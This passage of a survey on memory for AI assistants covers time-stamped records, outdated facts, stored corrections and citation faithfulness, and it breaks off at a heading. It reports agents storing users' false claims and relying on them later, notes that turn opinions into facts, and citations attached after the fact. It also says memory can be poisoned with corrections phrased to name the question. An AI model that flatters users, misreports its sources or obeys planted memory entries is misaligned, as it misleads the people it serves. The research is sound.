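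Much of *Time and Space* is still a plan. Its prototype searches 341 stored documents by words and by meaning, but the filter on valid time exists only as a specification, and the team has not run the planned evaluation.

Niksarli and Baheti tested their design on eight questions that required reasoning about time, which is too few to be conclusive. Ordinary search found the answer to five of them, and search with a date filter found the answer to three. They attribute the worse result to old versions crowding the list of results. However, removing candidates cannot push a surviving record down the list, so the filter may have removed the right record instead.

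### SodaMem: a time match as a bonus

*SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, August 2026) avoids most filtering by date. It stores seven things about every fact. The values below are invented.

| Field | Value for "We moved last Tuesday" |
|---|---|
| Kind | event |
| Predicate | moved home |
| Modality | happened, as opposed to planned |
| Times | mention June 12, occurrence June 9, valid from June 9 |
| Roles | the user's household, as the people who moved |
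| Source spans | "We moved last Tuesday" |
| Status | active |

The record separates three of the four times but has no recording time. When a new fact supersedes an old one, the system marks the old one as superseded and ends its valid time at the date the new fact took effect. It does not store the date on which it made that change, so a user could not use the record to find out why the courier went to the old address. The mention time is a good substitute when the software processes a chat immediately, but not when it processes chats overnight or imports files.

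In SodaMem, a language model reads each conversation and proposes facts, and it must quote a supporting passage for each one. Software then checks that the passage literally occurs in the message and rejects the fact if it does not. This keeps out facts with invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real passage. For example, if the user said "We may move next Tuesday" and the model proposed that they had moved, the fact would pass because the passage exists.

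The check also can't cover the date. An optional step converts relative phrases into dates, counting from the time of the conversation, and marks any phrase it can't convert as unresolved. This step runs after the passages are checked, and no passage contains "June 9". The citation therefore has to show the mention time along with the quotation, so that the user can redo the conversion.

When the user asks a question, SodaMem searches by links between facts and people, by matching words, and by meaning. It combines the results by adding fixed weights, whereas REMORA merges its results by rank. A direct hit through links or words adds 0.4 to a record's score, and a direct hit by meaning adds 0.2. A record reached by expanding from another hit gets 0.1 or 0.05. The score rises by 0.3 if the record falls within a period the question refers to.

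Suppose the user asks on September 12, "Which removal firm did we use two months ago?" The system interprets "two months ago" as July, but the user means the firm that handled their move in June. One record names that firm, and another concerns a different firm that took away a sofa on July 14.

| Record | Links | Words | Meaning | Time match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move, June 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
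| Sofa, July 14 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The right record narrowly ranks first even though the user got the month wrong. A filter on July would have removed it. If the search through links had missed the move, the record's score would have been 0.6 and the sofa would have ranked first.

Well-connected records also have an advantage, because each search adds up weights from up to ten starting points. A record reached through ten different link hits gets a total weight of 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 without matching the question directly.

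The system still has one hard filter, which excludes invalid facts, superseded facts when the question calls for current information, and facts whose known valid time doesn't overlap with the period in the question. A wrong valid time can therefore hide the right record.

A planning model can then call tools to search further, display a timeline, count, or calculate. A separate model writes the answer and must cite the records it selected.

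Wan and colleagues tested SodaMem on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. SodaMem answered 464 questions correctly (92.8%) in the best of three runs, and the median score was 90.6%. The same small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, planned the searches, wrote the answers and graded them, so an independent grader might give different scores.

The model grades each answer yes or no by comparing it only with a reference answer, so a correct date gets full credit even if its citation points to the wrong message. Wan and colleagues define an evidence-grounded answer as one whose cited records support every material claim, but they do not report how many answers meet that definition. They also have not tested the system without the date conversion, and they list reasoning about time among its main remaining weaknesses.

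Rajah provides better evidence that stored dates help. For each LongMemEval question, he built one set of linked facts and had four models answer from it, with and without the valid time next to each fact. On the 133 questions about time, average accuracy rose from 49.6% to 88.1%. Accuracy barely changed on questions about a single conversation, which suggests that the dates helped, not just the extra text. Adding dates had no such benefit for transcripts of company earnings calls, because they already name the quarter.

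He ran this comparison before fixing a fault that had kept long passages from reaching the model, so the exact levels may have changed. The experiment also measures answers, not citations. But users need dates for the same reason the model does, because neither can tell from undated records which of two events came first.

### Whether a fact is still true

Search by meaning is bad at finding the current version of a fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of a cyclist who changes teams. "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" match the question "Which team does he play for now?" about equally well. Across 468 real facts that had changed, plain search by meaning ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

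Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases. But for 97.4% of the questions, the five results given to the model still contained both an old and a current version. One of the two models Murshed tested did worse with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones. He also compared two methods that always returned the same top result and differed only in the other records they returned. When the records had no dates, one model's accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points between the methods, and the other's by 29.5.

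An assistant that keeps old records for inspection should therefore leave them out of the model's input unless the question is about the past. To do this, it must recognize when two records describe the same fact, which is difficult when statements use short names. A common method treats a new statement as an update if it is similar enough to a stored one. This method put the current version first 85.9% of the time when all statements used full names, but 51.3% of the time when later statements used forms such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

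Some facts go out of date even though the user never states a new version. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The new message doesn't mention cycling, but it makes the old record a poor basis for planning next week's commute. A citation to the old record would be correct, because the user did say it, but advice based on it would still be wrong.

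They built 400 such cases and asked three questions about each. The best plain model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When both messages concerned the same attribute, such as the user's home city, it was right 92.0% of the time if asked whether the old fact still held, but only 30.0% if the question took the old fact for granted. LightMem, a memory system, found the newer evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still answered 99.0% of those wrongly.

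Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that selects which older memories to retire whenever new information arrives. It scored 68.0%, using a much weaker model. Progress since then has been fast. On the harder half of the cases, where a change in one attribute undermines another, *TRACE* (2026) reports 91% and 90% for the groups it labels early and middle.

The same could happen to the 36-minute average for the clinic if all four trips started from the old address. After the move, the average would no longer predict the drive, although no record would contradict it. *PACMI* (2026) recommends tracking which memories depend on which others and keeping outdated ones as history. If the assistant recorded that the estimate depends on the starting address, the move could trigger a warning.

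Another approach gives each memory a shelf life. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, have a model estimate how perishable a new memory is, from almost 0 for stable knowledge to 1 for something fleeting, and how long it will be useful. Its weight then falls according to

exp(−perishability × age / useful period).

With a useful period of one day, a three-day-old note about a meeting room keeps 7% of its weight at a perishability of 0.9 and 86% at a perishability of 0.05. The useful period and perishability are also time estimates, and a user could correct them if the assistant displayed them. This matters because the design deletes most memories whose weight has fallen too low. Bhandari and colleagues warn that the design could silently lose medical or financial information if the model misjudged the perishability.

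The paper's results suggest that it may be simpler to give the model each memory's age. An ordinary system that wrote answers from retrieved memories was right on 62.7% of questions. Adding the age of each memory, plus advice on which types go out of date quickly, raised this to 67.2%. The shelf-life system scored 37.1%, but it returned the best-matching memory word for word instead of writing an answer, so the comparison is not a fair test of the idea.

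Sometimes the assistant should look up the information again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models do this or rely on what they found earlier in the conversation. They asked people which they would prefer after gaps of different lengths, and kept the cases with clear agreement. Without timestamps, the models' choices matched people's about as well as random guessing, which scores 50%. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Newer models may do better, but software can enforce a simple rule, such as checking a clinic's calendar again on the morning of an appointment. The citation can then include the time of the last check.

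### Citing a duration

Besides the inputs, the method and the spread, the citation for a computed duration should show how old the data are. With invented dates, the answer about the drive to the clinic could read:

> The estimate for the drive is about 36 minutes, the average of four trips between April 14 and May 26 (T1, T2, T3, T4). The slowest took 43 minutes, and leaving at 14:07 instead of 14:14 would allow for that. All four trips started from your old address.

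The last sentence may matter most, and the user probably wouldn't get that information from the average. The dates also help, since roadworks or a new school term can make a two-month-old trip misleading.

The assistant may save the 36-minute estimate to avoid repeating the calculation. Under the rule in *Time and Space*, later answers would still have to cite the original trips, not the saved estimate. The assistant also needs to save the calculation date so that it can update the estimate after a fifth trip.

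If the next trip is like the four past ones, each of the five is equally likely to be the slowest. The next trip therefore has a one-in-five chance of taking longer than 43 minutes, which would make even the 14:07 departure too late. It also has a one-in-five chance of taking less than 31 minutes, so the chance that it falls between 31 and 43 minutes is three in five. Many users would assume that "31 to 43 minutes" is more reliable than that.

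None of these memory evaluations tests whether users plan better with a range than with a single time, because they score answers and not how the answers are displayed. A range gives the user more to read, and the user may not know what to do with it. Giving two departure times with the reason for each, as in the example, at least lets the user choose between them.

Without past trips or jobs to average, a model can still give an estimate, but it may be badly wrong. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long they themselves would need for 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text, and then timed them. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two smaller open models estimated too low, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

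When asked afterwards, GPT-4o still estimated that some ten-minute jobs had taken 30 seconds. Garikaparthi explains that a model receives text, not elapsed time, and that its speed depends on hardware and network delays that the text does not mention. The models tested are no longer current, but this explanation does not depend on their age. The tests cover the models' own work, so they reveal little about how well a model can estimate how long a user's drive will take. They suggest that an assistant predicting when it will finish a report should cite logged times from similar jobs, or label its estimate a guess if it has none.

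## Tests of whether stored corrections change later answers

When a user corrects a bad estimate, the assistant can store the correction and cite it in later answers. The citation alone doesn't show that the correction affected the answer. In the clinic example, a language model could retrieve the parking correction K1, cite it, and still allow 5 minutes instead of 10.

### Early memories of user feedback

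Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, built one of the first memories of user feedback for a neural language model. Their base model wrote plans for everyday goals and sometimes made mistakes, such as a plan for seeing an alligator that allowed driving to the zoo and getting into the car to happen in either order. The user responded with a general rule, that people get into a car before driving. A separate model turned the rule into an edit of the plan, and the system stored the rule with the faulty plan. When a similar plan came up later, the system could retrieve the rule and apply it without asking again.

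The test used 72 faulty plans, each a variation on another plan in the test, so that feedback on one could help with the other. A model trained to make repairs without feedback produced exactly the right edit for 5 plans (6.9%). The system with recalled feedback did so for 12 (16.7%), and with the right feedback supplied directly it did so for 16 (22.2%). Exact matching is a harsh standard, since about half of a sample of "wrong" edits in a related test were acceptable repairs. In that related test, the rate of exact repairs was 38% with the right feedback, 3% with feedback meant for a different plan, and 3.5% with no feedback, so the benefit of this kind of memory depends on retrieving the right feedback.

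*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that lets users correct the beliefs behind an answer instead of the answer itself. TeachMe turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "a magnet can attract a penny". It generates a short list of premises from which the statement should follow, checks with its own model whether each premise is true, and discards the list if the model classes any of them as false. It then answers with the statement whose premises score highest. The explanation therefore determines the answer, unlike citations that a model attaches afterwards.

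In one example, TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user objects that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe accepts this correction but gives the same answer, now on the premise that magnets attract copper. The user marks that premise as false, and the answer changes. If TeachMe had not shown its premises, the user would have seen that the first correction didn't change the answer, but not why.

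TeachMe stores both facts. When someone later asks about a copper pan, it searches its memory for up to five facts that share words with the question and finds that magnets do not attract copper. It adds the retrieved facts to the model's input and, for each one, also makes the model try a list of premises that begins with that fact. The model never changes, so any improvement comes from the memory.

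The researchers first simulated a user who supplied the key fact whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one set of 500 new questions and from 73.6% to 75.9% on another set of 557. The simulated user had to correct only about 30% of the training questions, and supplying facts for all of them would have added no more than about one percentage point.

Eight colleagues of the researchers then taught TeachMe themselves, each spending an average of 19 minutes correcting five wrong answers. On 26 other questions that relied on the same five facts, accuracy rose from 38% to 55%. Of the 208 answers (26 questions for each of eight users), 41 went from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked a group of questions that were hard for TeachMe.

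A user told TeachMe that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, which helped it answer a question about how birds find places. TeachMe also retrieved this fact when asked which animal breathes with gills. The fact was irrelevant there, but it shifted the scores enough to change the answer from salmon to penguins.

Of 50 sampled answers that became right with the simulated user's help, 12 rested on an irrelevant fact and an incoherent list of premises. A correction can thus make an answer right without supporting it. In 27 of 50 sampled failures, the memory held the right fact but the search did not retrieve it. Only 6 failures came from bad reasoning, and in another 5, TeachMe produced a good argument for the right answer but scored a wrong one higher.

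Newer systems no longer require the user to open an explanation. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory that detects when a user corrects the assistant in ordinary conversation and updates the stored records accordingly. It leaves out corrections that apply only to the current task. For example, if a street fair makes parking difficult one afternoon, a request to allow 20 minutes for parking that day should not affect next month's trip.

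### What a correction record must contain

To cite a correction usefully, an assistant needs at least five pieces of information about it. The values here are invented.

| Field | Value for K1 | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | 5 minutes | what the assistant assumed before |
| New value | 10 minutes | what it should assume now |
| Source | the user: "Allow ten minutes to park at the clinic" | whether they said this, and in what words |
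| Time | March 3, 2026 | whether it is likely to be out of date |
| Scope | the clinic's car park | whether it applies to today's trip |

*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) measured what happens when stored corrections lack a scope, meaning the conditions under which they apply. The agent in the study makes its own corrections. After an action fails, it tries up to four small changes to that action from a copy of the same starting point, and software checks whether any of them does better. If one does, the agent may store the situation, the old action, the new action, the results of the check, and the correction's scope.

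Suppose a database query for people aged at least 18 uses "greater than 18" and misses everyone who is exactly 18. The correction is to use "greater than or equal to 18", but it applies only when the request includes people who are exactly 18. A later request for people strictly over 18 looks almost the same, but applying the correction there would make a correct query wrong.

Pu and colleagues tested the agent on 60 pairs of tasks with this kind of misleading resemblance. The rate of harmful memory use was 11.8% with the full records and rose to 34.2% when the researchers removed the conditions. Software had verified each of these corrections on its original task, so the harm came from applying them to tasks they didn't fit. A personal assistant has a harder job because users rarely state the conditions. Someone who says "allow ten minutes for parking" may mean one car park or all of them,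 and the assistant may have to ask.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of what two current personal agents had stored after a series of conversations. One kept outdated values in 27–47% of cases where the user had revised them. The other kept the stated limits for only 4–11% of the proposals that had them. Both also stored proposals the user had never accepted, and 86–100% of those records presented the proposal as a confirmed fact.

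The scope should also state which people it covers. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how memories lead agents to agree with users too readily, includes cases where an agent applies one user's preference to other people or to a shared decision. If K1 reflects how long the user takes to park, it may be wrong for a partner who borrows the account.

### LEDGER's rules for conflicting values

In LEDGER, the memory system by Islam and colleagues, a language model extracts possible facts from messages, but fixed rules determine which value is current when the store holds both an old one and a new one. Each property of a thing, such as the database that a payments service uses, has its own slot, and each value the slot has held is an entry with a start and an end.

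The rules depend on how much the system trusts each source. User messages, tool results and code changes have trust level 3. Documents have level 2 because they may be out of date. The assistant's own messages and its requests to tools have level 1.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce | no current value; source at level 2 or 3 | opens an entry |
| Hold | no current value; source at level 1 | keeps the value as unconfirmed until a trusted source states it |
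| Restate | same value as the current entry, from any source | adds the message to the entry's sources and keeps the higher trust level |
| Supersede | different value; source at least as trusted as the current entry | closes the old entry and opens a new one |
| Dispute | different value; less trusted source | keeps the value for audit but never gives it to the model |

Islam and colleagues illustrate the rules with the payments service's database.

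| Day | Source | Statement | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | PostgreSQL 14 | introduce | 14 is current |
| 3 | project's README file | Postgres 12 | dispute | 14 stays current |
| 5 | user | PostgreSQL 14 | restate | 14 now has two sources |
| 9 | log of a database migration | PostgreSQL 16 | supersede | 14 ends, 16 is current |
| 12 | user | asks the system to forget the database | deletion | no values remain |

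On day 7, the system answers "PostgreSQL 14" and can cite both of the user's messages. On day 10, it answers "PostgreSQL 16" and can cite the log, but it still answers "PostgreSQL 14" if the question is about day 6. On day 13, it abstains and explains that the user asked for deletion.

Mem0, a widely used memory system in which the language model decides on updates, overwrites old values. It correctly answered 27 of 93 questions about earlier dates, while LEDGER correctly answered 69. The systems differ in other ways too, so overwriting may not explain the whole gap, but an assistant can't cite a value it has overwritten.

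The rules have a weakness when used to cite corrections. Under "restate", the assistant's own repetition of a value is added to the list of sources, so a citation could present that repetition as independent support. An extended version, LEDGER+EP, avoids this because it does not extract facts from the assistant's messages.

The other weakness is that "supersede" treats every correction as a change in the world. Suppose the user says on day 6, "It was never 14, it has always been 15." The system closes the entry for 14 on day 6, so it would still answer 14 for day 2. The user could ask the system to forget the fact and then state the right value, but afterward it would abstain on questions about the earlier days. Storage with two clocks, one for when a fact was true and one for when it was stored, can record that the old value was wrong all along.

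Deletion erases every entry in the slot, including past, disputed and unconfirmed values, and leaves a marker that contains no value. Erasing every entry matters because a correction repeats the value it replaces. If an assistant deleted only the original parking record, K1 would still contain the 5 minutes.

LEDGER+EP also keeps the raw messages, so it has to remove those that state or mention the erased value. It then blocks them from entering the store again. It can still miss a message if the language model failed to extract its value and the message names neither the slot nor any erased value. Deletion also doesn't reach backups, cached responses or logs.

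### What LEDGER's tests show

Islam and colleagues tested the system on simulated coding sessions, in which facts change and sources disagree, and on 210 of the LongMemEval questions about long chat histories. LEDGER+EP can search the raw messages either on every question or only when LEDGER finds no fact. The last column of the table covers only the coding questions used in development. It counts those for which the model received at least one value that was outdated, too recent for the date in question, or from an overruled source.

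| What the model received | Held-out coding questions | LongMemEval | Questions with a wrong value in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 83.3% | 74.8% | 249 of 512 |
| LEDGER's facts only | 88.2% | 41.0% | 4 of 512 |
| Facts, with messages if no fact was found | 91.1% | 70.5% | 16 of 512 |
| Facts and messages every time | 91.8% | 74.8% | 193 of 512 |

The version that performs as well on LongMemEval as giving the model the whole history, with 1% of the text, gives the model wrong values in more than a third of the coding questions. Its answers are still good because the model usually uses the current fact, which comes first in its input. Scoring only the answers would miss this problem, but a user who opens the evidence might find two contradictory values. The version that searches messages only as a fallback is better for citations in work like this, where facts change and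 sources disagree, but it is about four points less accurate in long personal chats.

The trust levels helped LEDGER correctly answer 62 of 67 development questions about facts that a document or the assistant had contradicted, compared with 31 for the model given the whole history. Over a simulated 540 days, LEDGER's accuracy stayed between 85.0% and 93.3%, while accuracy with the whole history fell from 89.4% to 70.5%.

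These results are somewhat biased toward LEDGER, because the same team wrote the rules, the coding sessions and the correct answers. In those sessions, the user is always right when a document disagrees, and the rules are based on the same assumption. The LongMemEval result is more independent, but with 210 questions, the true difference between LEDGER and using the whole history could be about six points either way.

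The rules guarantee the right value only if four assumptions hold. The language model has to extract every fact correctly and assign it to the same slot each time. It also has to match each question to the right slots. The trust levels have to reflect how reliable the sources are. Finally, each fact has to become true when somebody states it, because the system uses the date of the message even when the report is late.

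LEDGER made 47 errors on the 512 development questions, and these show which of its assumptions fail. In 20 cases the model did not match the question to a slot, and in 16 it had missed the first statement of a fact. Four errors came from updates that the user or a tool had stated indirectly. No error came from applying a rule wrongly. The tests could not show how often late reports cause errors, because the simulated sources report every change when it happens.

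The trust order also puts a user's corrections at risk. Tool results have the same trust level as the user, so a later tool result can replace what the user said. If a phone measured 5 minutes for parking on one lucky day, that reading would replace the 10 minutes in K1.

### Corrections that the model ignores

A test of corrections has to rule out ways of passing that don't depend on the correction. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tasks in which some of the information changes partway through, fails any answer based on the old information. Otherwise an agent could ignore the correction and still pass. LEDGER's questions about updated facts also count the old value as wrong, but they don't separate a correction's effect from the effects of everything else the memory does.

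*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) isolates the effect of a stored correction on later answers. A precomputed memory is a model's saved internal state after reading a text, which lets the model answer later questions without rereading it. The saved state goes out of date when a fact changes, and rebuilding it takes a lot of computation, so an engineer might prefer to supply a correction alongside it.

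Shepard wrote texts of about 6,000 tokens (word pieces), each with one outdated fact, and questions that required combining two facts. The small model Llama-3.1-8B failed all 328 questions when it had only the outdated texts. It answered 228 correctly from corrected texts, and Shepard kept those for the experiment. When the model received the outdated text with one realistic correction beside it, it answered only about a third of the 228 correctly.

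The result was nearly the same when the model read the old text and the correction as ordinary input rather than from a saved state, as many assistants do when they retrieve an old record together with its correction. The clinic question also takes two steps, because the assistant has to combine the parking allowance with the time of the appointment. On questions about a single fact, the model used a lone correction about 63% of the time.

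How often the model used a correction depended heavily on its wording. The model used corrections that named the question they answered in 93% of cases, those that gave only the revised fact in 44%, and those that gave a label and a new value without mentioning the question in 11%. An assistant could therefore phrase K1 as "When working out when to leave for the clinic, allow 10 minutes for parking" instead of "Parking: 10 minutes".

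Naming the question in a correction is risky, because the model also adopted false corrections worded this way in 88% of cases. It was responding to the wording, not to whether the correction was true, so anyone able to write to the memory could exploit this. The assistant would also have to anticipate which questions a correction affects, and Shepard tested this wording with only one correction at a time.

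Adding more corrections, each to a different fact, made the model less likely to use the relevant one. With 512 corrections in the input, it used the relevant one in 9% of cases, or 24% if a search first selected the most relevant. Shepard's main model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current ones. The effect of naming the question also appeared in a second small model, but the exact rates may not apply to today's assistants.

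The experiment is another reason to keep old values out of the model's input. Software can still show them to the user in the citation.

A model that recognizes the newer record may still use the old one. In a case from *MemSyco-Bench*, a user asks for material on the theory of Indian classical music. The agent recommends suitable sources but links them to the user's former interest in texts and rhythms from the Pacific Islands. Such an answer could correctly cite the new preference even though the old one also influenced it.

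Corrections can also disappear when an agent rewrites its notes. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose notes wrongly placed it in a bathroom and described an empty pot as containing something. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next version of the notes corrected the room but not the pot, and a later version got the room wrong again. Keeping each correction as a separate record, instead of repeatedly rewriting one summary, should make this less likely.

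When a correction has no effect, an engineer needs to know whether the memory failed to keep it, the search failed to return it or the model failed to use it. *MemTrace* logs every memory operation with the information it read and wrote. An AI agent then follows the links from the original messages to the wrong answer. The more accurate version of the method found the faulty operation in 46% of 160 failures that people had traced by hand. That is useful for debugging but not reliable enough to tell a user why a correction failed.

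### Why the original evidence must survive

Some corrections point out an error without supplying the right value. Suppose a user says, "The slowest of those trips included a detour, so leave it out." If the assistant still has the four trip records, it can average the other three (31, 34 and 36 minutes), get about 34, and suggest leaving at 14:16. If it kept only "average drive: 36 minutes", it can't remove the slowest trip from the average.

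Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, studied such cases with simple problems. In one, 7 notebooks cost $4 each and 9 pens cost $2 each, so the correct total is $28 + $18 = $46. A false remark gives the subtotal for the pens as $27, so the model arrives at a total of $55. A short note carries this result into a new conversation, where the user says the subtotal for the pens is wrong and asks the model to check it.

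Neither of two models ever recovered the right answer when the note kept the wrong total and dropped the prices, because the total can't be calculated without them. They recovered it 99–100% of the time when the note kept the prices and dropped the total. Padding the note that lacked prices to at least the length of the other note did not help, so the difference came from the content rather than the amount of text.

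With an empty memory, Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 both declined to answer. With the note that contained only the wrong total, Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok 4.3 in 57%, although the user had just pointed out the error. Four of the eight models Kwon tested gave wrong answers in this situation, and the other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, abstained.

The models were this cautious only when they could decline to answer. When the software required a number, the models that had abstained repeated the old wrong total in 72–100% of cases. An assistant that fills in a departure time for a calendar entry could repeat an old error in the same way, so its software should let it leave the field empty.

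Kwon recommends keeping the source and dropping the conclusion if there is no room for both. Keeping both worked almost as well for the small model (95%) and perfectly for two stronger ones. It makes sense for an assistant that cites evidence to store both, because users need to recognize the average as the answer and check it against the trips. However, recovery ranged from 49% to 88% when a weak model wrote the notes from a single instruction to keep the source.

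### When the user is wrong

Most of the designs above assume the user is right, but users also make false claims, and an agent may store them. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the result persistent sycophancy. In the paper's example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and promotes a method of cataloging and keeping everything. The agent saves this as a preference. In a later conversation, the user doesn't mention the method but asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent tells the clients to catalog every item.

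The researchers wrote 1,600 tasks and ran them with 16 models in two agent systems. In each task, the user made a claim during a five-turn conversation, then asked three neutral questions in a new conversation. Only the agent's own notes carried over. When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not.

The agents chose what to save, so the comparison is not randomized. An agent that accepts a claim may be more likely to save it and to reach the same view later. But the rates still differed by 28.4 points between runs of the same task that did and did not save the claim, so differences between the claims cannot explain the gap. Newer models did better overall, but their rate still rose from 16.8% to 40.8% when they had saved the claim.

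Notes also gave the claim more authority than the user had given it in 38.8% of runs, for instance by turning an opinion into a fact or a standing procedure. In 25.0% of runs, the note left out that the claim came from the user. An assistant that cites such a note would present the user's own opinion back to them as independent evidence, so a correction record needs to include the source and, if possible, the original words.

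Mao and colleagues tested several remedies with one model, MiniMax-M3. In one of the agent systems, reliance on the claim in follow-up questions on the same subject was 36.3% without a remedy. It fell to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified lowered it to 27.8%, but they did not measure how much useful personalization would be lost.

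After two requests to correct or delete the note, about three quarters of the saved claims remained. A user who asks for a change should therefore be able to open the record and see whether it happened.

LEDGER's high trust in users makes sense for facts about their own lives, such as how long they need to park, but less so for claims about medicine or physics. If a TeachMe user had insisted that magnets attract copper, the system could have carried that error into later answers about pans and wires. For such claims, the citation should identify the user as the source, and the assistant should look for other evidence before relying on them.

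### What a cited correction should tell the user

An assistant should tell the user that it retrieved the correction and whether the correction changed the answer. The retrieval can be confirmed from the retrieval log, but determining whether the correction changed the answer requires a comparison with the answer the assistant would have given without it.

If software does the calculation, the comparison is cheap and exact:

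> I allowed 10 minutes for parking because of your March 3 correction (K1). With the earlier 5 minutes, I would have suggested leaving at 14:19 instead of 14:14.

This comparison needs the old value. If the software only removed K1, the calculation might include no parking allowance and give 14:24, a time the assistant would never have suggested. An answer that a model writes freely is harder to test, because the software has to run the model again with the old value or without the record, and the wording may vary by chance.

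A retrieved correction may also make no difference to the answer. If the user only asks what time the appointment is, K1 is irrelevant, and citing it would waste their time. If the user is driving to a different clinic, the assistant can briefly say that it did not apply K1 because K1 concerns another car park. The user can then object if they meant the correction to apply everywhere.

The most serious case is an answer that cites the correction and still uses the old value. Because the record contains both values, software can check, before the user sees the answer, which one was used in the calculation or appears in the text. This check would catch a parking allowance of 5 minutes, but not a subtler influence like the one in the music recommendation.

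## Experiments on whether a model used the record it cites

Software can check which parking allowance an assistant used, but not whether it took 15:00 from the clinic's email or from the calendar entry, since both give that time. If the assistant cites the source it didn't use, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the answer reads the same. To find out which source it used, someone has to change the model's input and run it again.

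Some systems don't need this kind of test because their citations are unfaithful by design. The model writes an answer without citations, and a second search then attaches documents that match the answer.

Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition of a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or use other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant material elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

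### Planting words in another passage

Their own experiment used irrelevant material. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words from a cited statement and adds them to the end of a passage the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the edited passage among the five.
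4. The experimenter checks whether the statement now cites the edited passage.

The passage that the model first cited stays in the input and still supports the statement. If the model now cites the passage with the copied words instead, those few words were enough to change its citation.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, on real search questions with passages from Wikipedia. They planted the words in three kinds of passage and counted the cases in which the original statement reappeared. The model cited the edited passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when it was a relevant passage the model had left uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

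Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited that passage instead.

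They also added a control without planted words. An edited input may change a citation for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they subtract how often the model cites the passage anyway:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

Their main variant plants the words in a retrieved but uncited passage. The control for this variant must be zero, because taking the words out restores the original input, and the model, which always picks the most probable next token, reproduces its original answer. When the researchers instead swapped in a passage from a different question, they had to measure the control. The model cited that passage without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

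The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planted words, the model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the experimenters had chosen passages it already cited. With planted words, it cited them 79–90% of the time, counting a citation anywhere in the new answer. The attributable rate is therefore negative, though without the control the 79–90% would look like widespread post-rationalization. Counting only citations for the copied statement gives a rate of 11–20%.

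The control subtracts nothing in the main variant, so it can't explain why Command R+ followed the words in 57% of cases and Qwen in no more than 15%. The models and counting rules differ. Khan and Bhuyan also required exactly one citation per sentence, so a model could cite the edited passage only by dropping the original, whereas Command R+ could cite both.

### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan's larger question was whether training a model to find correct answers also improves its citations. They compared Qwen with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning, in which software checked each final answer and rewarded correct ones. The table gives the attributable rates for the main variant.

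| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was detectably better than the base model, and R-Search was 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). This is unsurprising because none of the three rewards depends on whether a citation is faithful, so an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage loses no reward.

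The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. An improvement of that size on the NQ questions would halve the base model's rate, so the experiment could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. For Search-R1 on those questions, the confidence interval runs from an improvement of 6.9 points to a deterioration of 4.2.

The agents had also been trained to search repeatedly, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Using fixed passages makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the agents cite when they choose their own evidence.

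### What a moved citation shows

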